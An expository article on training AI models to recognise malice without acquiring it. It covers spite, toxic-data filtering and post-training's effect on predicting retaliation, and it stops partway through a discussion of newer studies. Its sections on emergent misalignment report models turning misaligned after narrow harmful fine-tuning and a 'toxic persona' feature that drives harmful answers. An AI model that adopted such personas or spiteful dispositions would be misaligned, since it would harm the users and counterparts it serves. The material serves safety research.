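# Training AI systems to understand malice without becoming malicious: tagged pretraining, gradient routing and character training

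## Knowing what malice is and being malicious

Several training methods aim to teach an AI model about malicious behaviour without making it malicious. Developers want models to have this knowledge because AI systems moderate forums, screen payments for fraud, and negotiate or trade with other parties' software, and some of the people and programs they deal with are hostile. A system serves its users badly if it cannot recognise hostility or predict where it will lead, and worse if it has become hostile itself.

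Knowing what malice is and being malicious are hard to separate in large language models, because the models learn most of what they know from text that people wrote, including threats, abuse and the boasts of people who enjoyed doing harm. Deleting such text before training is the simplest remedy, but it makes a model worse at detecting toxic language. Researchers have looked for ways to keep the text and control what the model learns from it. Some label good and bad passages with special symbols (control tokens). Some use gradient routing, which confines what the model learns from chosen data to a removable part of the network. Others train the assistant to have a character that knows about malice and rejects it. Most of the experiments concern toxic language, hazardous biology or cheating on tasks, and few study spite or sadism directly, so any claim that their results extend to malice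 needs a separate argument.

### Spite

Malice is a loose word, but one part of it, spite, has a usable definition. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton called an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it has an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences. The word "intrinsic" excludes a robber who hurts people only to get their money, while "under some conditions" includes agents that are harmless most of the time. The definition covers three kinds of spite. Generalised spite is directed at anyone, vengeful spite at those who, in the agent's view, have wronged it or broken a norm, and group-specific spite at the members of some group. Macé and colleagues consider generalised spite rare among humans and the wish to punish wrongdoers ubiquitous, which suggests that if a model is trained on human writing, its training data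 will contain far more vengeance than indiscriminate cruelty.

A spiteful agent is less averse to conflict than a selfish one, because the damage to its opponent offsets part of its own losses. It also values winning more, because the loser ends up with less. It will therefore risk a damaging fight where a selfish agent would settle.

An agent may punish out of spite or to deter the next offence, and Macé and colleagues want AI systems to be able to punish for deterrence. The motive is easiest to see where deterrence is impossible. They quote a review of research on human revenge in which Jackson and colleagues (2019) report that people in economic games retaliate even against partners they know they will never meet again, and base the severity of a punishment more on the offence than on its effect on future harm.

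Economists study such motives through choices that require people to give something up. In the money-burning game of *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), workers earned a flat £1.00 plus up to £1.00 for correctly solved tasks. Other participants, the deciders, then received £2.25 plus £0.40 that they could spend on cutting the workers' bonuses. The experimenters told the deciders that nobody would gain money from the cuts. Because the design singled out workers who had looked up a language model's estimate, it measures something closer to vengefulness than to generalised spite.

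Language models can face similar choices. In *Outraged AI* (2025), a model watched one player divide 30 points with another and could then give up some of its own 10 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The amount it had to give up varied from 0 to 9 points. A model that gives up points to do this shows that it is willing to punish unfairness. Before calling it vengeful, we would also need to know whether it still does so when the punishment cannot teach anyone anything.

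Macé and colleagues describe four ways a model might become spiteful. Spite can work as a commitment, since others give way to an agent that they expect to fight whatever the harm to itself. It can be a shortcut to reward when training selects agents by their score relative to rivals, because hurting the rivals then helps. A model can copy it from people who retaliate without benefit. It can also come from poor generalisation, as when a habit of deterrence becomes disproportionate vengeance. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on worst-case outcomes of advanced AI, spent part of 2025 investigating whether models become spiteful when trained on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always another's loss. It had not published the results when it reviewed the year. Control tokens, gradient routing and character training mainly affect what a model copies from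 people, so a model could show no spite after any of them and still become spiteful in later, competitive training.

### Knowledge and disposition

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way, which is different from knowing about that way of acting. A fraud investigator and a fraudster may know the same tricks with invoices and shell companies, but only the fraudster tends to use them to commit fraud when an opportunity comes up.

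Some professions require this combination. *AS 2110*, a standard from the PCAOB, which regulates company auditors in the US, requires the key members of an audit team to brainstorm how managers could commit and conceal fraud in the accounts, and how someone could misappropriate the company's assets. They must set aside any belief that the managers are honest. They also consider what pressures might push managers towards fraud, what opportunities exist, and what in the company's culture would let people excuse it to themselves. An auditor who does this well reasons from the fraudster's aims without sharing them. Honest auditors need this knowledge, though it would be just as useful to an auditor who turned to fraud.

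*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, makes a similar distinction between cooperative dispositions and cooperative capabilities. It suggests that developers might reduce vengefulness and a bias towards zero-sum thinking by modifying the human-generated data or the training process. But the data that could make a model vengeful may also teach it how vengeful opponents behave.

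### Four tests of what a model retains

Adversary modelling, the knowledge discussed here, has three parts. Recognising an adversary means telling from the evidence that an agent is hostile, even when its messages are polite. Predicting means estimating what the agent will do next, for instance after a refusal. Simulating means producing what the agent would say or do, for example to give a company's staff a convincing extortionist to practise against. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. A simple filter may flag abuse reliably but be unable to write it, and a model that writes a good villain's monologue may wrongly predict what a real extortionist does when the victim refuses to pay.

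The remaining test is whether the model can use the knowledge in default mode, with no special token, prompt or extra module switched on. A training method's usefulness against adversaries often depends on this. Suppose a developer puts everything a model knows about manipulation into a module that stays off in ordinary use. An investigator who already suspects manipulation can turn the module on, but a model in an ordinary conversation gets no such warning. It would have to recognise the manipulation to know that it needed the module. A second system could watch for manipulation, but it would then need the knowledge in its own default mode.

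Keeping the knowledge always available is also risky. A model that can simulate an extortionist on request might also do so unrequested, and a clever user may find a way to elicit this behavior. A training method therefore has to be judged on its effects on recognition, prediction, simulation and default mode individually, and separately on how malicious the model is.

### What a wrong estimate of spite costs

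A small bargaining problem shows why prediction matters even to an agent with no hostile intentions. Two agents have 100 units to divide, and the opponent demands 60. Accepting leaves 40. If the agent refuses, a self-interested opponent settles for 50, while a spiteful one destroys everything. With p as the probability that the opponent is spiteful, refusing is worth

50 × (1 − p) + 0 × p = 50(1 − p).

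This exceeds the certain 40 only if p is below 0.2.

An agent that believes p is 0.05 expects 47.5 from refusing, so it refuses the 40. If p is really 0.4, it gets 30 on average, a quarter less than it turned down. An agent that believes p is 0.4 when it is really 0.05 accepts the 40 and forgoes an expected 7.5. Errors that don't cross the threshold lose nothing because they don't change the choice. For example, an agent that believes p is 0.05 when it is really 0.15 refuses, which is still the better choice.

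An agent that could tell the two kinds of opponent apart would do even better. It would refuse the self-interested ones and give in to the spiteful ones, for an expected payoff of 50(1 − p) + 40p, or 50 − 10p. When p is 0.4, that is 46, compared with 40 for the best policy that treats every opponent alike.

Spite can explain why an opponent would destroy 100 units rather than take half. Suppose the opponent values an outcome at its own share minus k times the other side's share, where k measures its spite, and values total destruction at zero. It then prefers destruction to any share of its own below 100k/(1 + k). For a purely selfish opponent, k is 0 and any positive share is better than destruction. At k = 0.5, the opponent rejects anything under about 33. At k = 1.2, the limit is about 54.5, so it would destroy everything rather than accept an even split, but it would accept the 60 it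 asked for. A vengeful opponent may have no spite until the refusal, which it takes as an injury.

The destruction counts as costly conflict under the definition in Clifton's essay on advanced AI systems, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, because both sides would have preferred the 60–40 split. Clifton thinks it unlikely that an agent would lose nothing from conflict. Milder spite matters because it shrinks the range of settlements that an agent prefers to a fight, as the rising limit in the formula illustrates, and leaves the other side less room for misjudgement.

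The agent in the example fails because it is uncertain about the opponent's willingness to fight, and such uncertainty is one of the standard explanations of war between rational parties. Asking the opponent does not help, because a selfish opponent gains 10 units if the agent believes it is spiteful. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that such failures come from strategic incentives rather than from a lack of ability, so general progress in AI may not remove them. Better knowledge of how spiteful agents differ from agents that only bluff would at least make the estimate of p more accurate. The agent needs that knowledge in default mode, because demands of this kind are not labeled.

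### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training begins with pretraining on an enormous body of text. At each point in a document, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure measures the error by comparing these probabilities with the token that actually follows. It then computes the gradient, which gives how fast the error would rise or fall with a small change to each parameter, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this over the whole body of text produces a base model, which can write a plausible continuation of almost any document.

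Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers set up dialogues between a user and a character named the Assistant, then adjust the parameters further to make the replies they prefer more probable. Gradient routing modifies the gradient to control which parameters a document can change, and therefore where in the network the document's effects can be stored.

### Why text by many authors teaches both

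The pretraining objective is to predict text, and it makes no reference to character. But text is easier to predict if you can infer what sort of person wrote it. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tested this idea on a toy encyclopedia with three types of author: A-types believed one set of statements, B-types believed a different set, and O-types believed all of them, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements, each by a single author, and trained a small network to predict the text. The articles had no author labels.

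The network learned to tell the authors apart anyway. A simple linear classifier could identify an author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an unseen article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time. So training on prediction alone had taught the network both to recognise an author's type and to write as that type, although the network as a whole held neither set of beliefs.

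Experiments on real text give similar but less tidy results. Andreas describes one by Radford and colleagues (2017), who trained a network on 82 million product reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the network predicted whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy. The experimenters could make the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews by fixing that unit at a high or low value.

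Put as a formula, an ideal predictor of text by many types of author, a, computes

P(next token | text so far) = Σₐ P(a | text so far) × P(next token | a, text so far).

The factor P(a | text so far) represents recognition, the probability that the author is, for example, a vengeful one. The factor P(next token | a, text so far) describes what such an author would write next. Reading off these probabilities is prediction, and sampling text from them is simulation. Real networks only approximate the sum and do not keep its terms in separate places, which is a large part of why it is hard to remove one and leave the other. The formula has no term for the model's own goals. In this picture, a malicious disposition would mean a high weight on malicious authors where nothing in the text calls for one, especially in the Assistant's replies.

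A model of authors also learns which traits go together. A reader's comment under *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* cites a study by Moshagen and colleagues (2018) of 1,261 people, in which spitefulness correlated at 0.74 with psychopathy and at 0.59 with both sadism and Machiavellianism. If human writing reflects those correlations, a model can treat spite in a message as some evidence of manipulation. Similarly, training that strengthens one of these traits in the Assistant might also produce the others, though a survey of humans can't establish that.

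Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend this account to finished assistants. They compare a base model to an author who has to understand the psychology of every character in a story, including the unpleasant ones. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, while the other characters remain available to the network. On this view, a model can understand villains thoroughly and still have a decent Assistant. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is and, in particular, whether the network might have goals that belong to none of its characters.

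Emergent misalignment provides some evidence for this account. It occurs when a finished model is trained further on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified an internal feature, the "toxic persona", that pushes a model towards such answers when researchers amplify it. In the pretraining data, the feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. A feature that represents such characters in text can therefore also help cause harmful behaviour in the Assistant.

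Playing a villain may still differ from being misaligned. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), models answered a questionnaire on moral values while playing eight toxic characters, including a vengeful prison guard. The characters scored low on care and fairness, but none matched the profile of models that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. The researchers concluded that the Assistant character had broken down in those models rather than been replaced by a villain. Eight characters and one questionnaire are thin evidence, but if the conclusion holds, some harmful behaviour has little to do with what a model knows about malicious people.

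*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether reading about malice makes a model malicious. The researchers trained four openly available models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, after which 17% to 35% of the models' answers to a set of open-ended questions were misaligned. Amplifying one feature in an otherwise well-behaved model raised the share to 62%, more than the harmful training had. The researchers then searched a million web documents for those that most activated such features, and found recurring stories of villains, domination and harmful agency.

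Training the models further on these human-written documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had generated from the same material did. Vetter and colleagues do not yet know whether the answer format or the machine-generated phrasing is responsible. An effect of format would fit the account of Marks and colleagues, since a story about a villain describes somebody else, while an answer to a user's question shows how the Assistant itself behaves. The result weakens the argument that such documents should be deleted because a model adopts the behavior it reads about. It does not show that the documents are harmless, because a short round of extra training on a finished model has much less influence than pretraining, when the villain features formed.

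## What a model loses when toxic text is deleted before training

Most large developers filter their data before training. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and sorted the filtering methods into eight categories, including lists of banned words and classifiers that score text for toxicity. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, lists filtering harmful content from pretraining data as one of the two parts of its developers' safety work. Researchers also use filtering as the baseline when they test control tokens.

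Developers filter abusive text out of training data in the hope that the model will not write abuse. This does reduce abusive output, but it also removes the examples from which the model could learn to recognise abuse.

### The filtering experiment of 2023

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured both effects. They started from two public collections of text: C4, a 2019 scrape of the web, and the Pile, which combines 22 sources such as books, code and court filings. They scored each document with the Perspective API, a classifier the company Jigsaw trained on comments from online forums. Its score, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that a text is toxic.

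The researchers deleted every document that scored above a threshold and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on the rest. They repeated this with thresholds of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, where a lower threshold deletes more documents. They also tried an inverse filter, which deleted the least toxic documents.

To measure recognition, they trained each model further on labelled examples of offensive or hateful language and tested it on new ones. The score is the probability, in per cent, that the model ranks a random toxic passage above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50. To measure toxic generation, they gave each model the openings of web texts, without any further training, and sampled 25 continuations of each. They then counted the openings that produced at least one toxic continuation, again according to Perspective. These are some of the results for C4:

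| Training data | Documents kept | Recognition: ToxiGen | Recognition: DynaHate, round 4 | Toxic continuations of toxic openings | Toxic continuations of harmless openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse filter | 92% | 91.4 | 85.7 | 87.8% | 49.6% |
| Unfiltered | 100% | 91.1 | 84.2 | 84.6% | 41.8% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 86% | 90.5 | 82.8 | 71.3% | 34.8% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 76% | 90.5 | 81.9 | 65.2% | 30.0% |
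| Threshold 0.3 | 61% | 90.2 | 75.6 | 55.0% | 19.8% |

With the strictest filter, recognition fell by an average of 5% across all the test sets and toxic generation by 52%. On the Pile, they fell by about 3% and 31%. The recognition and generation figures are not comparable, because only the recognition test included extra training on labelled examples, which could restore some of the recognition lost to filtering. Even after that training, filtering lowered the score on DynaHate, a collection of deliberately difficult examples, from 84.2 to 75.6, which removed a quarter of the model's advantage over guessing.

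Pretraining is expensive, and Longpre and colleagues did not repeat their runs. They report the unfiltered C4 model in two comparisons, and its recognition score on the same test set is 91.2 in one and 93.1 in the other. A change of a point or two on a single test set therefore means little, but the drop on DynaHate is much larger.

### Why the same deletion causes both losses

If a filter deletes a forum thread in which an argument turns into a threat, the network gets less practice at recognising abusive writers and at writing as they do. These two skills correspond to the two factors in the formula for text by many authors.

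Filtered models may simply be worse at everything because they have less to learn from. Longpre and colleagues also found that they answered general questions less well, and having less text may well explain that. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) trained small models without the 3.4% of sentences that were toxic or hateful. Performance fell slightly, but removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered it just as much.

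The loss of recognition depends on which text is deleted rather than how much. Longpre and colleagues also tested a quality filter, which deletes pages that don't resemble Wikipedia, books and similar sources. At its strictest, it removed more than half of C4, yet recognition of toxic language rose by 1.8%.

Some of the fall in toxic generation also reflects a loss of knowledge. When a text opens with abuse, more abuse is often the most likely continuation, so a model that writes it is predicting well. Harmless openings are a better measure of a model's disposition to write abuse, because they don't make abuse a likely continuation. The rate of toxic generation after harmless openings fell by half, so filtering does seem to weaken that disposition as well.

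Welbl, Glaese and colleagues found the same earlier, in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). When they filtered C4 down to 22% of its documents, the share of harmless prompts that the model continued with toxic text fell from 44% to 17%. They also asked people to rate samples from their detoxified models, because Perspective had both filtered the data and scored the output. The raters agreed that toxicity had fallen overall, but they often disagreed with the high scores that Perspective still gave to some passages.

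### Leaving toxic text in and suppressing toxicity later

Longpre and colleagues advised developers to prioritise a model's ability to recognise toxic text during pretraining, since other methods can curb toxic output afterwards. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, proposed that training on toxic data makes those later methods more effective.

Their argument is geometric. As a network processes text it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, which we can treat as points in a space with many dimensions. Networks often represent a concept as a direction in this space: the further the activations lie along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. This is a linear representation. A network needs more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, and some overlap. Li and colleagues define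 the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept,

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|,

where each v is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 for a concept at right angles to all the others and 1 for a concept that shares its direction with another.

Entanglement matters because one way to suppress a trait is to push the activations back along its direction. Pushing by α against trait i also moves them by α(vᵢ · vⱼ) along the direction of concept j. If toxicity overlaps with medical vocabulary by 0.8, a push of 10 units against toxicity shifts the medical concept by 8 units, and the model may write worse about medicine. With an overlap of 0.2, the shift is only 2 units. A less entangled trait can therefore be pushed harder with the same damage to other concepts.

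To see what determines entanglement, Li and colleagues trained a tiny network on sequences from three artificial sources. The network had to represent 12 features in four dimensions, so their average entanglement could not fall below √((12 − 4)/(11 × 4)), or about 0.43. In practice, most features had about 0.8. When one source supplied little of the training data, its features were more entangled than the rest, but the difference shrank as the researchers added data from that source. They suggest that the same happens to toxicity in cleaned web text, where it is rare.

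They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, on clean C4 text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. The share of 4chan text rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two training runs at each step. Every model got the same amount of clean text, so a lack of it cannot explain any differences between them.

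As the share of 4chan text rose, the models became steadily better at answering whether a passage was toxic. Li and colleagues also fitted probes, linear classifiers that each try to detect toxicity from the activations of one small component of the network. Average probe accuracy was about one percentage point higher with 25% of 4chan text than with none. The number of components with very accurate probes also grew, which matters more for suppression. But an accurate probe only shows that a direction separates toxic from harmless text, not how much that direction overlaps with other concepts. Lower entanglement in the real models is therefore an inference from the tiny one.

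The suppression method was inference-time intervention, which pushes the activations of selected components (here the 30 best) away from toxicity as the model generates text. In the results below, toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and error is the model's average prediction error on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

| Intervention | Toxicity on ToxiGen: clean data | Toxicity on ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts: clean data | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan | Error: clean data | Error: 10% 4chan |
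|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without intervention, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model, but it was less toxic at every strength of intervention. The advantage was large on ToxiGen, where a weak intervention made the 4chan model less toxic than a strong one made the clean model, and raised error much less.

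The results on RealToxicityPrompts are less clear. A medium push on the 4chan model and a strong push on the clean model gave similar toxicity at a similar error. The strong push raised the 4chan model's error by 0.61 and the clean model's by 0.28. Lower entanglement should have made the 4chan model's increase the smaller one, unless the same setting pushes the two models by different amounts.

The benefit peaked when 4chan made up 10% of the data. Beyond that, toxicity under intervention rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's. Li and colleagues expect developers to find the best share for their own models rather than treat 10% as a general rule.

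Results with ordinary post-training are more informative about a model's default behaviour, because intervention has to stay switched on. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, toxicity on ToxiGen was 38.9 with clean data, 27.5 with 10% of 4chan text and 26.9 with 15%, but rose to 29.3 with 20%. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, the toxic data reduced toxicity by less than two points at any share.

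### Later results for and against

There seems to be no direct replication of this experiment yet, and related work from 2025 and 2026 has mixed results. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimated which tokens in the training data contributed most to toxic output and suppressed their influence during training. This cut toxicity by up to ten times relative to an uncensored model and up to three times relative to methods such as direct preference optimisation. A developer can therefore get low toxicity by reducing what a model learns from toxic text, but low toxicity does not show that the model can still recognise abuse.

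*No Safe Dose* (2026) found that training image generators on more unsafe images led to more unsafe output. Models trained on no unsafe images still produced some unsafe output, apparently because they could combine harmless elements into harmful pictures. Later fine-tuning on only safe images raised the rate of unsafe output in every condition. If text models behave similarly, filtering gives less lasting protection than a test straight after pretraining suggests.

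Reducing a model's toxicity after pretraining does not have to harm its ability to recognize toxic text. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) fine-tuned a finished three-billion-parameter assistant to write less toxic text, and the assistant became better at spotting implicit hate speech in tweets. This result fits the advice of Longpre and colleagues. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of training text about AI, likewise credits toxic data with helping models represent what they should avoid.

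The strongest evidence for deletion concerns technical knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered out text related to biological threats, and the resulting models resisted attempts to teach them the material through as many as 10,000 steps of further training. To reconcile this with the toxicity results, the paper suggests that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents but not for propensities such as rudeness, which a model can show without precise knowledge. Malice involves both, so a filter might remove knowledge of how to launder money through shell companies, but the willingness to hurt someone for its own sake requires no facts that a filter could target.

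A model can still recognise a subject after text about it is deleted from the training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest then scored near chance on medical exams, but probes could still separate medical text from other text almost as well as in an unfiltered model. When individual medical tokens were removed rather than whole documents, the model also learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than the unfiltered one.

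Rathi and Radford think that such a model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This would not work for toxicity, because a filtered model has still seen most of the words that abusive people use, in other contexts. It would work even less well for fraud, which uses the same words as ordinary business, such as those for invoices, deadlines and apologies. The filtered medical models also had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. An AI system that negotiates with strangers needs to make finer distinctions like this one, such as between an opponent who is bluffing and one who would rather see both sides lose.

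### Toxic wording and hostile intent

The toxicity filters in these experiments select text by its wording. As Welbl and colleagues explain, Perspective counts an utterance as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it would probably make someone leave a discussion. A swindler wants the victim to stay, so nothing in a message that befriends a lonely pensioner and apologetically asks for a short loan would trigger the filter. The filter might delete a newspaper report that quotes a stalker's threats, although the reporter means no harm and the article may explain what the stalker did next.

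*ToxiFrench* (2025), a study of toxicity detection in French, has one category for hateful proposals put in polite or apparently kind language ("deceptive benevolence") and another for reporting offensive speech without agreeing with it ("quoting without endorsement").

Classifiers miss polite hostility in practice. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, Perspective was one of the two worst at detecting implicit hate speech, and positive words such as "brave" and "respect" caused the services to pass hateful sentences. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) describes a Chinese chatbot whose replies received low average scores from Perspective for toxicity and insult. When the researchers read the replies, they found hurtful remarks phrased as jokes and slang.

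Filters also differ in what they remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran several on samples of web text. The word list used to build C4 mostly caught sexual terms, while a list of hate terms caught words such as "slave" and the phrase "married to". One toxicity classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that another flagged. So datasets "filtered for toxicity" can contain quite different text, and none of these filters targets hostile intent.

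For a developer worried about malice, this kind of deletion therefore removes the wrong material. It leaves polite manipulation in the data, along with any disposition a model might pick up from it, and discards text that could help a model understand hostile people. Longpre and colleagues found that the books in the Pile were unusually toxic and profane but also unusually well written, and that toxic documents in C4 were on average 2.5 times as long as the rest. A novel with a cruel character may reveal the character's motives, plans and reaction to defeat, but a document filter triggered by the language discards the whole novel.

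This difference may show in the recognition scores. With the strictest filter, the score fell by 8.6 points on DynaHate but by only 0.9 on ToxiGen, which consists largely of subtle hostility towards minorities. Perhaps the filter left most of the subtle hostility in the training data. The extra training on labelled examples could also explain the smaller drop.

Rewriting toxic passages would preserve more of the content than deleting them. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), models trained on rewritten text became much less toxic, with almost no loss of performance on other tasks. But a faithful rewrite of an extortion letter makes the language polite and keeps the threat. A model can still learn from the threat, for better or worse, but it sees fewer examples of how extortionists really write.

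### How far the results carry over to malice

The two main experiments covered only part of recognition, one of the four tests for adversary modelling. They tested whether a model could identify toxic language in short passages, but not whether it could identify a hostile agent from a series of polite messages or predict what such an agent would do after a refusal. They also did not measure simulation on request, because the models produced the toxic continuations without being asked to play an abuser.

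There is also little evidence on how well models recognize toxic text in ordinary use. Longpre and colleagues measured recognition only after training the models specifically for it. Li and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by giving their models four worked examples and a yes-or-no question, but they ran this test without the intervention that makes the models polite. That intervention pushes a model's activations away from a direction that the model may use both to write abuse and to notice it, so it could make the model less able to tell that a user is threatening it. Repeating the test with the intervention switched on would show whether it does.

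The argument of Li and colleagues extends to malice only if malice has a reasonably distinct linear representation, as toxicity seems to have, and if the added data shows the trait clearly. The first condition may not hold, because spite, greed and vengefulness can lead to the same threat for different reasons, and a model might represent them separately or not at all. The second depends on the kind of data. Posts on 4chan are openly abusive, so a model can connect the wording with the attitude, but a fraudster's emails look like honest ones, and a model that saw only the emails would learn little about malice. Training data on malice would have to include what happened afterwards, such as the victim's money disappearing.

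## How well post-trained models predict retaliation and portray villains

Longpre and colleagues advised developers to leave toxic text in the pretraining data and curb toxic output later. Developers do much of that work in post-training, which may also give the assistant a written character. The advice depends on a model keeping what it learned about hostile people when post-training makes it polite. Researchers have partly tested whether models do this by having them predict how people act in games and having them play villains.

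### Predicting people's choices in repeated games

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of models. Each pair consisted of a base model and a post-trained version from the same organisation. The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game:

- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round. If they never agree, both get nothing.
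- In persuasion, a seller recommends a product of good or bad quality to a buyer in each of 20 rounds. The seller profits from every sale and so has a reason to lie.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchange price proposals, and either can walk away to deal with someone else.
- The repeated matrix games are ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, and of the Battle of the Sexes, in which the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

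Shapira and colleagues gave each model the rules and the history of a game up to some decision, then took its prediction from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers rather than from a written response. If a model gave "accept" a probability of 0.60 and "reject" 0.30, with the rest spread over irrelevant words, the predicted chance of acceptance was 0.60/(0.60 + 0.30), or about 67%. The researchers then correlated the predictions with people's actual choices, and the model with the higher correlation was judged the better predictor.

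The researchers left out a pair of models if either model put less than 80% of its probability on valid answers, or if both models' correlations were below 0.3. This removed about half of the 480 possible comparisons, but base models also won the majority under every other threshold the researchers tried.

| Game | Human decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|---|
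| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
| Total | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |

Base models' advantage grew with model size. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation was 0.22 among models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 among those with at least 14 billion. In persuasion, base models won 14.5 comparisons for every loss when the seller knew the product's quality, and so could knowingly deceive the buyer, but only 2.3 when the seller did not know it.

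Base models received plain text and post-trained models received the chat format used in their training, but this difference probably did not cause the result. Base models still won by 5 to 1 when both received plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat format, which base models had never been trained on.

Shapira and colleagues also varied the instructions in bargaining and negotiation. With the standard prompt, base models predicted more accurately than post-trained models in 101 comparisons and less accurately in 5. The count was 105 to 3 when the prompt asked the models to predict what a human would do, 92 to 5 when it cast them as outside observers, and 100 to 6 with a "selfish" prompt that gave the player a self-interested role. So telling an assistant to expect selfishness doesn't restore the accuracy lost in post-training.

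### Where post-trained models predict better

The result reversed when the players had no shared history. Shapira and colleagues tested the models on 2,416 matrix games that people had played only once, and on 1,001 choices between two lotteries, which involve no opponent. Post-trained models won by 4.1 to 1 on the one-shot games and by 2.2 to 1 on the lotteries. They were also ahead in the first round of three of the repeated games.

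| Decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The first-round margins in negotiation and persuasion are small enough to be chance, but the one in bargaining is not.

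Shapira and colleagues explain the pattern as a normative bias, in which post-training shifts a model's predictions from what people do towards what people approve of. Post-training rewards the fair and cooperative answers that human raters prefer. In one simple decision, people often behave roughly as they are supposed to, so the bias does little harm to the predictions or even improves them. But over several rounds, people start to bluff, bear grudges and retaliate.

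The mathematics of post-training shows how this could happen. Many methods maximise a reward while penalising the model for moving away from the base model. The best policy under such a rule is

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β),

where π₀(x) is the base model's probability for answer x, r(x) is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model expects an insulted player to retaliate with a probability of 40% and to accept with a probability of 60%. If raters score acceptance one point higher and β is 0.5, the odds of acceptance rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the probability of retaliation falls to about 8%. If people in that position really retaliate 40% of the time, the post-trained model will be badly wrong, although it has lost no facts about them.

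"Normative" can refer here to the cooperation that raters approve of or to game theory's Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. These standards conflict in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the equilibrium is for both players to defect. In the one-shot games, the predictions of post-trained models correlated with the equilibrium at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for base models and 0.62 for people's own choices. This is evidence of a shift towards textbook answers rather than approved conduct. The difference matters for predicting malice, because a model biased towards textbook answers would expect a vengeful opponent to be more calculating than it is, whereas a bias towards approved conduct would lead the model to expect too much kindness.

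General damage from post-training can't explain the results, because a damaged model should also have done worse on one-shot games and lotteries. But post-training could still make a model worse at using a long history of play, whatever the history contains. Shapira and colleagues leave this possibility open. A test on long games in which people stayed cooperative would help distinguish this from a normative bias, which should do little harm to predictions there.

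### Newer models

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found the same kind of loss in more recent models. It assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability each model gave to the participants' actual responses. Post-trained models did worse than their base models in every domain, including economic games. The average effects were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason.

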